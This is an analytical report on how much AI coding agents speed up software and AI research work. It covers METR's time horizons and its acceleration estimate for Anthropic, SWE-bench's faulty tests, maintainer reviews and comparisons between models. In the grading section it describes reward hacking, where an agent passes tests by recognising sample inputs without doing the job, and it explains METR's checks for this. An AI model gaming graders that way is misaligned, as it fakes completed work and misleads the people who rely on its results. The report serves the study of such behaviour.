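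The count of lines may also be inflated. In METR's first trial, developers added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57), though this comes from only ten developers using much older models. If Anthropic's code is wordier by the same factor, the real increase is about 4.4 times, and Kwa's range for research output falls to between 1.84 and 2.08.

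Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the recent growth. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times its old level. That figure then rose to 5.8 times the old level in early 2026 and 8 times by the second quarter, though the newer models don't seem much wordier than earlier ones. This is a fair point about the later growth, but Kwa also accepts that code could become more bloated once researchers no longer have time to read it.

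Much of the extra code may be barely useful. At METR, Kwa has seen people generate a diagram of every dependency between a project's tasks, and redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. The model already assumes that extra code becomes less valuable as the amount grows, but in practice its value could fall faster.

Kwa suggests a minimum value for such code. Suppose a tool would take 25 hours to build by hand, and an agent lets someone build it in one. If they choose to spend that hour, the tool should be worth at least an hour of their normal work, or 4% of the value of 25 hours of that work.

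That argument, like the rest of the derivation, assumes that people choose tasks sensibly. Kwa doubts this too, because writing code with an agent is often more fun than it used to be, so a researcher might keep coding after it has stopped helping the research. A commenter on a copy of Kwa's note described another way that the amount of code can grow faster than results. Their team could test more product ideas at lower cost, but found good ones only about as often as before.

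### Why 0.25 and 0.5 can both be right

Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of about 0.25 from the GitHub data. But Kwa argues that the figure at Anthropic must be at least 0.5, because a much lower one would mean that coding was absurdly fast and took up almost none of a researcher's time.

The two estimates concern different inputs. The GitHub figure is an estimate of how well extra code can make up for a shortage of the human work needed to turn code into commits, pull requests and releases. Kwa's is an estimate of how well extra coding can make up for a shortage of a researcher's other work. A release has to be good enough for strangers to use, whereas a researcher may need a script only to answer one question.

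Assumptions about time matter even more. With human work fixed, an elasticity of 0.25 gave only 1.26 times the output. In Kwa's equations, it gives about 2.5 times, because researchers who barely need to code have nearly twice as much time for everything else. But that result requires coding to be about 270 times as fast and take up 1.5% of their time, which is hard to believe.

Kwa's minimum of 0.5 also depends on the eightfold increase being real. If the increase is only 4.4 times once wordiness is discounted, the same equations allow an elasticity of 0.3, with coding 20 times as fast and taking up 11% of a researcher's time. That scenario is about as believable as the one Kwa accepts at 0.5, and it brings the elasticity close to the GitHub estimate. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how much time its researchers now spend coding.

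### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Doubling what researchers produce wouldn't double the pace of AI progress, because their experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which 2.83 times the research output makes AI research 1.77 times as fast. Kwa's estimate can therefore fit with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was still well short of doubling its overall pace.

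By autumn, Anthropic's models seemed to be improving twice as fast as before. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff studied internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated how fast the models were improving, not how much each person produced.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

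The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the ratio to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

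Benchmark scores for unreleased models significantly affected the estimate, although METR didn't test those models itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Mythos arrived and an otherwise steady pace. The internal models make that reading much harder to defend. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence still concerns tasks with clear answers. It may therefore not carry over to messier work.

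METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this estimate that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Readers can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. The company had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it said this information could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and describe it in general terms, so the public knows roughly what is missing but has to rely on METR's judgement of it.

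The assessment also doesn't show how much faster individual researchers have become. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, tries to estimate this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better methods and more training compute, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both people and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, researchers' work must speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to perhaps 10 times.

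Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12x, which is close to the estimate that doubling overall progress would take a speed-up of about 10 times, but the match could easily be luck. Using slightly different assumptions, Redwood Research calculated in April that the same doubling would take a speed-up of only about 5.3 times.

### Who benefits from a high figure?

Anthropic sells Claude Code and has filed to sell shares to the public, so it gains if customers and investors believe that agents make engineers much more productive. OpenAI has a similar interest in Codex. These interests are a good reason to ask how a company chose its measure and what it left out. But they don't show that a figure is wrong, because a company with excellent agents would be as keen to publish a high figure as one with mediocre agents.

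Anthropic can also benefit from a low figure. Its safety policy requires it to recognise a threshold when AI doubles the pace of progress. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI had made research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version, where it said it had plausibly already passed that mark. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

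METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. In this case, outside scrutiny raised the figure.

METR has interests of its own. It took no payment for the assessment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models and needs the company's cooperation for future work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR disclosed all of this, along with its concern that it might later lose access to companies if it criticised redactions.

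## What do benchmark scores say about everyday software work?

Benchmark scores are good evidence that coding agents are improving fast, but they don't reliably show how much of the agents' work a team could use without changes. METR asked open-source maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed a well-known benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for how strictly they judged human work. Scores can also understate what the newest models can do, because many of the tests are now too easy for them.

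### A task, a hidden test and a pass rate

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. One of the best known for coding agents is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented as a human-checked selection from an older benchmark. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects, each based on a real issue that somebody fixed with a pull request. The agent gets a description of the issue and the code from before the fix, then edits the code. A program then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen, including tests from the original pull request. If they pass, the task counts as solved, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved.

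The bug in the invoice program could become a task like this. If the hidden tests left out foreign currencies, an incomplete repair would pass. A correct repair would fail if the tests called a function by the original developer's name for it and the agent had chosen another, even though the customer's complaint never mentioned the name. A pass rate can therefore be too high or too low without anybody cheating.

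### Turning pass rates into hours

A score of 60% means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the tasks are. METR's time horizon expresses the result in hours of skilled human work instead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The curve can be written like this:

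chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*)

Here, *t* is how long the task takes a person, *H* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *k* sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, that chance is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%.

GPT-5, a frontier model of August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted at the time. A curve through those two points has a *k* of about 0.8 and gives these predictions:

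| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The 50% and 80% horizons are far apart because an agent's success rate falls gradually as tasks take people longer. The decline is gradual because human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for an agent. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If human time predicted difficulty perfectly, an agent would solve every task below its horizon and none above it, and the two horizons would be the same.

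The same curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, and very short ones. But for someone who wants to hand over work without checking it, the relevant success rate is closer to 99% than to 50%.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon doesn't measure that speed, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

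### How firm is a 12-hour horizon?

In February 2026 METR estimated a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes for Opus 4.6. On 3 March it corrected a calculation error and lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. The figure for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, was about five hours. According to Understanding AI, METR's David Rein wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers nearly two years of progress at the old pace, with horizons doubling a little less than twice a year.

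Most of the noise comes from a shortage of hard tasks. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails. If a set contains only four very long tasks and the agent solves two, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, but the best models still failed few of the tasks. In May it added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

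The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, but the horizons changed much more. METR averages only successful human attempts, and accounting for the failed ones raised horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because a task that some professionals fail is harder than the successful times suggest. If METR's human times were all off by the typical difference between one person and another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which might also affect the doubling time.

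Even a reliable doubling time is hard to interpret, because some doublings are more difficult than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon also looks unreliable, because it falls within this 2-to-30-minute range, where a small change in the success rate could move the horizon a lot.

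So the claim that agents have been improving quickly at these tasks is much firmer than any particular number of hours.

### What would maintainers have merged?

METR (2026) tested how well SWE-bench Verified predicts what a project would accept. Four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-generated pull requests. These covered 95 of the benchmark's tasks and five models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and nearly all had passed the automated tests. The maintainers said whether they would merge each change or request revisions, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it.

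The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which their projects had merged years earlier. They would now have merged only 68% of them. Reviewers are evidently strict, inconsistent or both, so METR adjusted the agents' results to allow for this. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and passes the tests on 50, and the maintainers would merge 17 of those. METR divides 17 by 0.68 to get an adjusted score of 25, half the agent's benchmark score.

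On average, the maintainers' score was 24 percentage points below the automated one, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the scaling, the gap was 35 points. Even when METR counted any change that the maintainers judged to be more than 80% of the way to mergeable, the scores were still roughly half of the automated ones.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the issue or broke something else. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4's rate of acceptable changes was hardly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many changes that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. A score based on acceptance alone wouldn't show this progress.

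The agents may still have been capable of writing acceptable code, because each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can read a reviewer's comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. But the comparison favored the agents in one way, because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The tasks were also small, with the human fixes changing about 17 lines on average.

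Many changes that pass the tests still need more work. That makes it a little less surprising that METR's first trial found a slowdown, at a time when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of these tasks on their own.

It is unclear whether the gap between the maintainers' score and the automated score is closing. Across all five models, the maintainers' score rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the automated score. But when METR left out GPT-5, the only model that hadn't led the field when it came out, the difference shrank to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12. The newest model in the study predates Opus 4.5, so the study can't show how today's agents would do.

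### Leaked answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its standing. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-bench Pro as its successor. One reason was contamination, meaning that the tasks or their answers have got into the models' training data. The projects are open-source, so training data collected from public code may include the fixes. A model that has memorized a fix can pass without being able to solve a similar problem in a company's private code.

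The other reason was faulty tests. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined the tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected working solutions. That works out to about 16% of the whole benchmark, or some 82 tasks. If no honest solution could pass any of them, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best models were already close to that, so the slow progress may have been due more to the tests than to the agents.

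OpenAI had a commercial reason to retire a benchmark that Anthropic's models had usually led, but the tasks are public, so anyone can inspect the tests.

Switching to another benchmark may not solve this. OpenAI reports finding more coding tasks with flaws like those in SWE-bench Verified, and attributes the problem to how people make such benchmarks. Developers write a pull request's tests to check one specific change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers, and the issue description may leave out some of what they agreed.

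Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* reported in June 2026 that Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If some of SWE-bench Pro's tests also reject working solutions, part of the remaining 19.7% is due to faulty tests rather than the model's errors, and a difference of a few points between two models may mean little.

METR's own tasks are harder to memorise, but a laboratory could still train for them. *How to game the METR plot* points out that public documents describe what many of the tasks involve, and that only about 14 of the tasks behind the chart took a person between one and four hours. Many were cybersecurity contests, so a laboratory could raise its model's horizon by training it on similar contests. None of this shows that any laboratory did so.

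### Tidy tasks and gamed graders

A benchmark task has to give the agent all the information it needs and have a result that can be graded clearly. The developer with the invoice bug may have to ask the accounts department which rounding rule applies, and may find that two colleagues disagree. METR found in its earlier research that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole rather than by automatic tests.

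METR's human times also come from people who are new to the code. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. An established employee might need 20 minutes for the same task, so an agent with a two-hour horizon wouldn't necessarily save that employee two hours.

Automatic grading also allows reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing grade without doing the job. If the visible tests for the invoice program use three sample invoices, an agent could write code that recognises those three and returns the expected tax. METR looks for reward hacking with keyword searches and language models, then has several people review suspicious runs and correct the scores. A benchmark without such checks may count reward hacking as success.

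### When scores are too low

An agent can also fail a task that the same model could have completed with a better setup. It may run out of tokens, or its harness may handle a tool badly. Before each evaluation, METR tries several harnesses on a small practice set and fixes any spurious failures. Afterwards, it checks whether the agent had enough tokens. This is one reason an evaluation takes a week or two. If someone runs a benchmark in an afternoon with a default setup, a low score may reflect the setup rather than the model.

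A test that is too easy can hide progress, the opposite problem to a test that leaks. Once two models pass almost everything, their scores look the same even if one is far better at work the test doesn't include. Cotra's forecasts show how easy it is to underestimate progress. On 14 January 2026, Cotra's median guess was a longest horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15. By early March, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, Cotra already considered the forecasts much too conservative, though the interval around that estimate was too wide to say by how much.

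When a model is too capable for the usual tests to measure, evaluators have to use other evidence, as METR (2026) did with Mythos 5.2, a later Anthropic model. METR judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It relied mainly on one demanding task, a version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and in an interview. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain. These methods are reasonable for such a model, but they depend more than the usual tests do on the evaluators' judgement and the developer's candour.

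### Harder tasks, fuzzier marks

METR responded to this problem on 20 November 2026 with an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

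In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed a new evaluation of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that verdict alone leaves out most of a year's improvement. The outlet also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

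The results may be uneven because models get the most practice at the kinds of task that benchmarks measure best. Laboratories train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. Benchmarks have favoured such tasks for the same reason. High scores will therefore tend to exaggerate how well models do other work.

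A computer can only partly check much everyday coding work. It can check whether an invoice program still passes its tests, but not whether the new design will be easy to change next year. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

### Twenty-seven hours or twelve minutes?

OpenAI and Google have published horizons for work inside their own companies, and these are far shorter than the benchmark horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the two at 80% reliability. Extrapolating METR's chart from other benchmark scores gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes.

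Those ratios compare the best model from any company with the models OpenAI and Google were using. When Naam instead uses the benchmark estimate for each company's own model, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. They are still enormous, and Naam concludes that charts based on benchmarks are badly misleading about what AI can do today.

Part of the gap may come from how the horizons are defined. The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation well beyond 16 hours, the point at which METR stopped trusting its older tasks. METR also measures how long newcomers take, so if the companies' figures reflect how long their own experts would take, those figures will be shorter for the same work.

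Real work also includes requests that nobody could complete, such as fixing a fault in a system the agent has no permission to open. Naam discusses this objection. Even a small number of such requests can greatly shorten an agent's horizon. If 15% of an employer's tasks are impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks. On GPT-5's curve, that cuts the horizon from 25 minutes to about 5, even though the agent is no less capable.

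A fivefold reduction alone wouldn't explain a ratio of 33, but combined with the difference between newcomers and experts, it could explain much of it. The rest probably reflects the messiness of real work. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on tasks its employees assigned than on METR's original tasks, which were easier to check, and that people disagree about what this gap means.

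### One employer's standard

Epoch AI tested models more directly by giving them some of its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included the two top models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

The result is a good counterexample to the idea that a model with a leading benchmark score can take over a colleague's work, but how far it applies to programmers is less clear. Epoch studies trends in AI, which is different work from maintaining an invoice program. The index isn't specific to software either. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, led Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed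 it 164 to 167 on software.

Testing more tasks at Epoch wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose agents meet the required standard on 20% of tasks at one firm and 70% at another. Testing a thousand tasks from the first firm would give a precise estimate of its rate but no information about the second firm's. Testing six models doesn't help either, because all six were given tasks from the same employer. To learn about employers in general, researchers would need to sample tasks from many of them, even if each supplied only a few.

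The standard expected of an employee is also demanding. A draft that falls short of it may still save a colleague half a day, or it may take longer to fix than to write from scratch, and testing against the standard doesn't distinguish between these cases. A human employee has also usually had months to learn what an employer wants, so some of the model's shortfall could come from missing background knowledge rather than lack of skill.

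Epoch's result is more persuasive alongside the internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The three employers do different work and measured it in different ways, but all found that models did worse on real tasks than their benchmark scores suggested. However, all three work in AI, and none is a typical buyer of coding agents.

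## Are the two sides judging the same tools?

Often they aren't. Someone who asked a free chatbot a few questions in 2025 and someone who now pays for a coding agent have used very different tools, and each may describe their own tool accurately. But this difference explains less of the disagreement among professional developers, many of whom use the same frontier models and still disagree about how much they gain.

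### Free chatbots and paid agents

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, argued that two groups were talking past each other. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, the first group had tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode and formed an opinion from its silly mistakes. The second used the latest models, such as Opus 4.6, in Codex or Claude Code for professional programming, mathematics or research. Karpathy wrote that the voice mode would "fumble the dumbest questions" while OpenAI's best paid agent could spend an hour restructuring an entire code base.

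The two groups differ in the work they do as well as the model they use. Models have improved faster at programming, where a computer can check much of the work, than at giving advice. Someone who uses the best model to write speeches may be less impressed than a programmer with the same subscription.

The first group is far larger. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reports that OpenAI has more than 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, or about one in eighteen. Even fewer people use coding agents.

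But people also choose whether to pay. Suppose 1,000 developers try the same agent for a month, and 400 find it useful. If 350 of those 400 keep paying, and so do 50 of the other 600, then 88% of subscribers find the agent useful, compared with 8% of those who cancelled, although everyone used the same tool. So if people who pay for AI are more impressed by it, that doesn't prove that the better model caused their better opinion.

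### Same model, different conclusions

Karpathy's argument works well against people who dismiss coding agents because a chatbot gave them a foolish answer. It also applies to developers who gave up on Claude Code in the summer of 2025 and never tried it with Opus 4.5.

Differences in tools can't explain why the developers in METR's first trial, who mostly used frontier models of the time, thought AI was speeding them up when it wasn't. Such differences also can't explain why METR's own staff, all using Claude Code in the same month, had such different time savings, or why Hong found that even the leading models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees.

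The argument about shipped software also survives, because it doesn't depend on how well the newest agent writes code.

### Eight hours with an older or newer model

If different models explain much of the disagreement, similar people doing the same job should get very different results when they use different models. METR tested this in the pilot it published on 30 November 2026. It randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, which is about four months older. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, which gives an existing model extra training to adapt it to a new purpose.

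METR found that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which is a speed-up of about 1.8x.

Developers had less reason to refuse to take part in the pilot than in METR's previous trial, because everyone got a capable model. METR thinks the previous trial probably missed the most active adopters, who may be of most interest. In the pilot, METR also chose the task, so participants couldn't withhold the tasks that suited AI best. Refusals might return if the gap between the two models grew, since a regular Fable user might not want to spend a day with a much weaker model.

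The 1.8x speedup is relative to Opus 4.6, not to working by hand. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast on this task as working by hand, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 added 19% to their time, as older tools did in METR's first trial, Fable 5 would make them about 1.5 times as fast.

A 1.8x speed-up also describes how much sooner people reach the same result, not how much faster the finished script runs. Suppose people with Opus 4.6 cut the script's running time from 60 minutes to 22 in the first 4.4 hours, then to 20 by the end of the day. People with Fable 5 get to 20 minutes after 4.4 hours, which makes them 1.8 times as fast by METR's measure, though their script is only two minutes quicker at that point. The last improvements are usually the hardest to find, so a modest difference in results can correspond to a large difference in working time.

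This was a single task, and it suits AI well because an agent can time the script after every change. METR also published the work as a research note, which gets less review than its full studies. The result is reasonable evidence that four months of progress can matter a lot on a technical problem, but weak evidence of how much it matters for ordinary work.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A US export control directive inadvertently provided some evidence about ordinary work when it cut off every customer's access to Fable 5 for 19 days. The cutoff began on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released the model. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which had scored about 11 points lower on SWE-bench Pro.

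*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) uses a difference-in-differences design to compare 297 developers who had used Fable 5 before the ban with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The government decided when people lost Fable 5.

While Fable 5 was available, the share of pull requests its users merged within seven days was only 1.4 percentage points higher than during the ban. The 95% interval ran from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. Hua also examined five ordinary upgrades to newer Claude models in 2026 and found no improvement in the merge rate. Developers who upgraded merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't, but the interval ran from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more.

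The merge rate had little room to rise, since the developers who later used Fable 5 were already merging 93% of their pull requests within a week. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers who opened them had merged 95% themselves, and nobody else had approved 90% of them. A merge therefore mostly meant that the developer was satisfied. If Fable 5 wrote cleaner code, or did the same work in half the time, the merge rate might not change. The weekly count could reflect saved time, but only if developers used that time to make more pull requests.

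Many users also didn't go back to Fable 5 after the ban. Before it, 82% of their pull requests named Fable 5, but only 27% did in the two weeks after the model returned, which dilutes any effect in the comparison. Hua estimates an effect of 2.7 points on pull requests that actually used Fable 5, still too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Hua suspects that developers mostly give agents work that the older model could already do. In support of this, developers didn't write longer descriptions, mention more files or add more new features after upgrading. If Hua is right, the result doesn't conflict with METR's pilot, because METR gave people a demanding problem, while Hua observed developers who chose their own.

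Experienced users describe something similar. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds Fable 5.2 not much better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story and therefore partly an advertisement, reports a test by Cognition, which makes coding agents. On the hardest part of the test, an earlier Opus model scored about 10% and Fable 5 about 30%.

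Two experts could use the same two models and disagree about whether the better one is worth having, because a developer who writes compilers might see a huge difference between them, while one who fixes invoice bugs might see none.

### Did eight cheap models match Mythos?

People who judge frontier models by a free chatbot will underestimate them. The opposite error is to treat an ability as unique to frontier models when a much cheaper model also has it. A dispute from April 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether someone has made this second error.

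That month, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws in important software. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that could give an attacker complete control of some machines. Anthropic released the model to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so they could secure their systems before others had similar tools.

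Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, reported that eight cheap models had all found the FreeBSD flaw too, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Fort concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model. Fort works for AISLE, which has a rival system for finding such flaws. The Decoder covered the result under the headline *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* lists the security expert Bruce Schneier and the commentators Gary Marcus and Cal Newport among those who quoted AISLE's findings.

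The cheap models had a much narrower task than Mythos. Fort gave them the one function that contained the flaw, explained where its data came from, and asked them to look for security problems. Mythos had to find that function in a large code base, and then built a working attack. Fort says the experiment didn't test either of those abilities, but people can easily leave out that caveat when they repeat the result.

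A reader then pointed out that one of the cheap models still reported a flaw after the code had been repaired. Fort gave the faulty and repaired versions to six models, three times each. All six found the flaw every time, but only one recognised the repaired code as safe every time. Three called the repaired code vulnerable in all three runs. A program that labelled all code vulnerable would also have found the original flaw, so a perfect detection score means little without a test on safe code. The models weren't just guessing, though, because they also worked out roughly how much space the faulty code had left in memory.

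False alarms matter more when nobody has narrowed the search. Suppose a code base has 10,000 functions, and ten contain a serious flaw. A model that finds all ten but also flags 20% of the safe functions produces 2,008 reports, of which about 1 in 200 is real.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* made the search slightly harder by giving models a whole file. The file contained another flaw that Mythos had found, this one in the operating system OpenBSD. Five models had eight attempts each, and none produced a completely correct finding. Qwen 3.6-plus, which Semgrep counts as open-source, came closest. It picked out the right function every time but presented it as the main problem only once. The three frontier models in the test, including Opus 4.6, did no better. These results suggest that Fort's cheap models got a lot of help from being shown where to look.

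AISLE later described a simple system that reproduced one of Mythos's results without anyone pointing it to the relevant code. That is a fairer answer to Anthropic, but the system was less successful at finding flaws that AISLE had discovered earlier. Cheap models can clearly do some of the analysis that made Mythos famous, and a good harness can narrow the search for them. But eight correct answers about one function don't show that they could have done the whole job.

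### Same tasks, repeated runs

A fair comparison gives both models the same tasks and starting information, and either the same harness or the best one available for each. If one model can run tests and the other can only answer a single question, the result partly measures the difference in tools.

Each model also needs to be tested several times, because a difference between single runs could be luck. The Decoder reports that when the security firm Vidoc tested models on the OpenBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 reproduced it in all three runs and GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

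The project behind Ruby on Rails, a popular toolkit for building websites, ran each model 63 times on its programming tasks. Ruby on Rails (2026) reports that GLM 5.3 Flash succeeded in 52 runs, or 83%, at about five cents a run. Grok 4.6 also scored 83% but cost fifteen times as much, so the higher price did not bring a higher score on these tasks. However, even if all the runs were independent, a comparison of this size could reliably detect only a difference of about 13 points or more.

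The budget is harder to equalise. Giving each model one attempt favours the expensive one, but giving each the same money may buy the cheap one hundreds of attempts. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on the tests behind a well-known index. A company needs to know which model costs less per accepted code change, including the cost of the time people spend checking it.

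### Cheap attempts and expensive reviews

If a developer keeps trying until a reviewer accepts the work, and every attempt has the same chance of success, the average cost is:

cost per accepted change = (cost of running the model + cost of review) / chance of acceptance

In this invented example, a reviewer costs $100 an hour and takes 6 minutes to check each attempt at an easy task and 30 minutes to check each attempt at a hard one. The acceptance rates for the hard task are similar to the scores in Cognition's test.

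| Task and model | Running cost | Review cost | Chance of acceptance | Cost per accepted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, cheap model | $0.20 | $10 | 90% | $11.33 |
| Easy, frontier model | $4 | $10 | 95% | $14.74 |
| Hard, cheap model | $1 | $50 | 10% | $510 |
| Hard, frontier model | $20 | $50 | 30% | $233 |

The cheap model costs less on the easy task because both models nearly always succeed. It costs far more on the hard one, because people have to review an average of ten attempts to get one they can use. If the cost of review were left out, the cheap model would seem less expensive there too, at $10 per accepted change against $67 for the frontier model. In this example, the frontier model becomes the cheaper choice for hard tasks once a review costs more than $8.50, or about five minutes of the reviewer's time.

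Automatic tests can reverse the result again. If a program could reliably reject every bad attempt, a person would review only the good one. The hard task would then cost $60 with the cheap model and $117 with the frontier model. Semgrep similarly argues that, for finding security flaws, it can make sense to run a cheap model ten times if it costs a tenth as much. This works only if the tests catch the errors a reviewer would, and many projects don't have such tests.

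It also works only if another attempt has a real chance of success. A 10% success rate may mean that the model solves each task one time in ten, or that it always solves one task in ten and never solves the others. In the second case, retrying the other nine wastes money.

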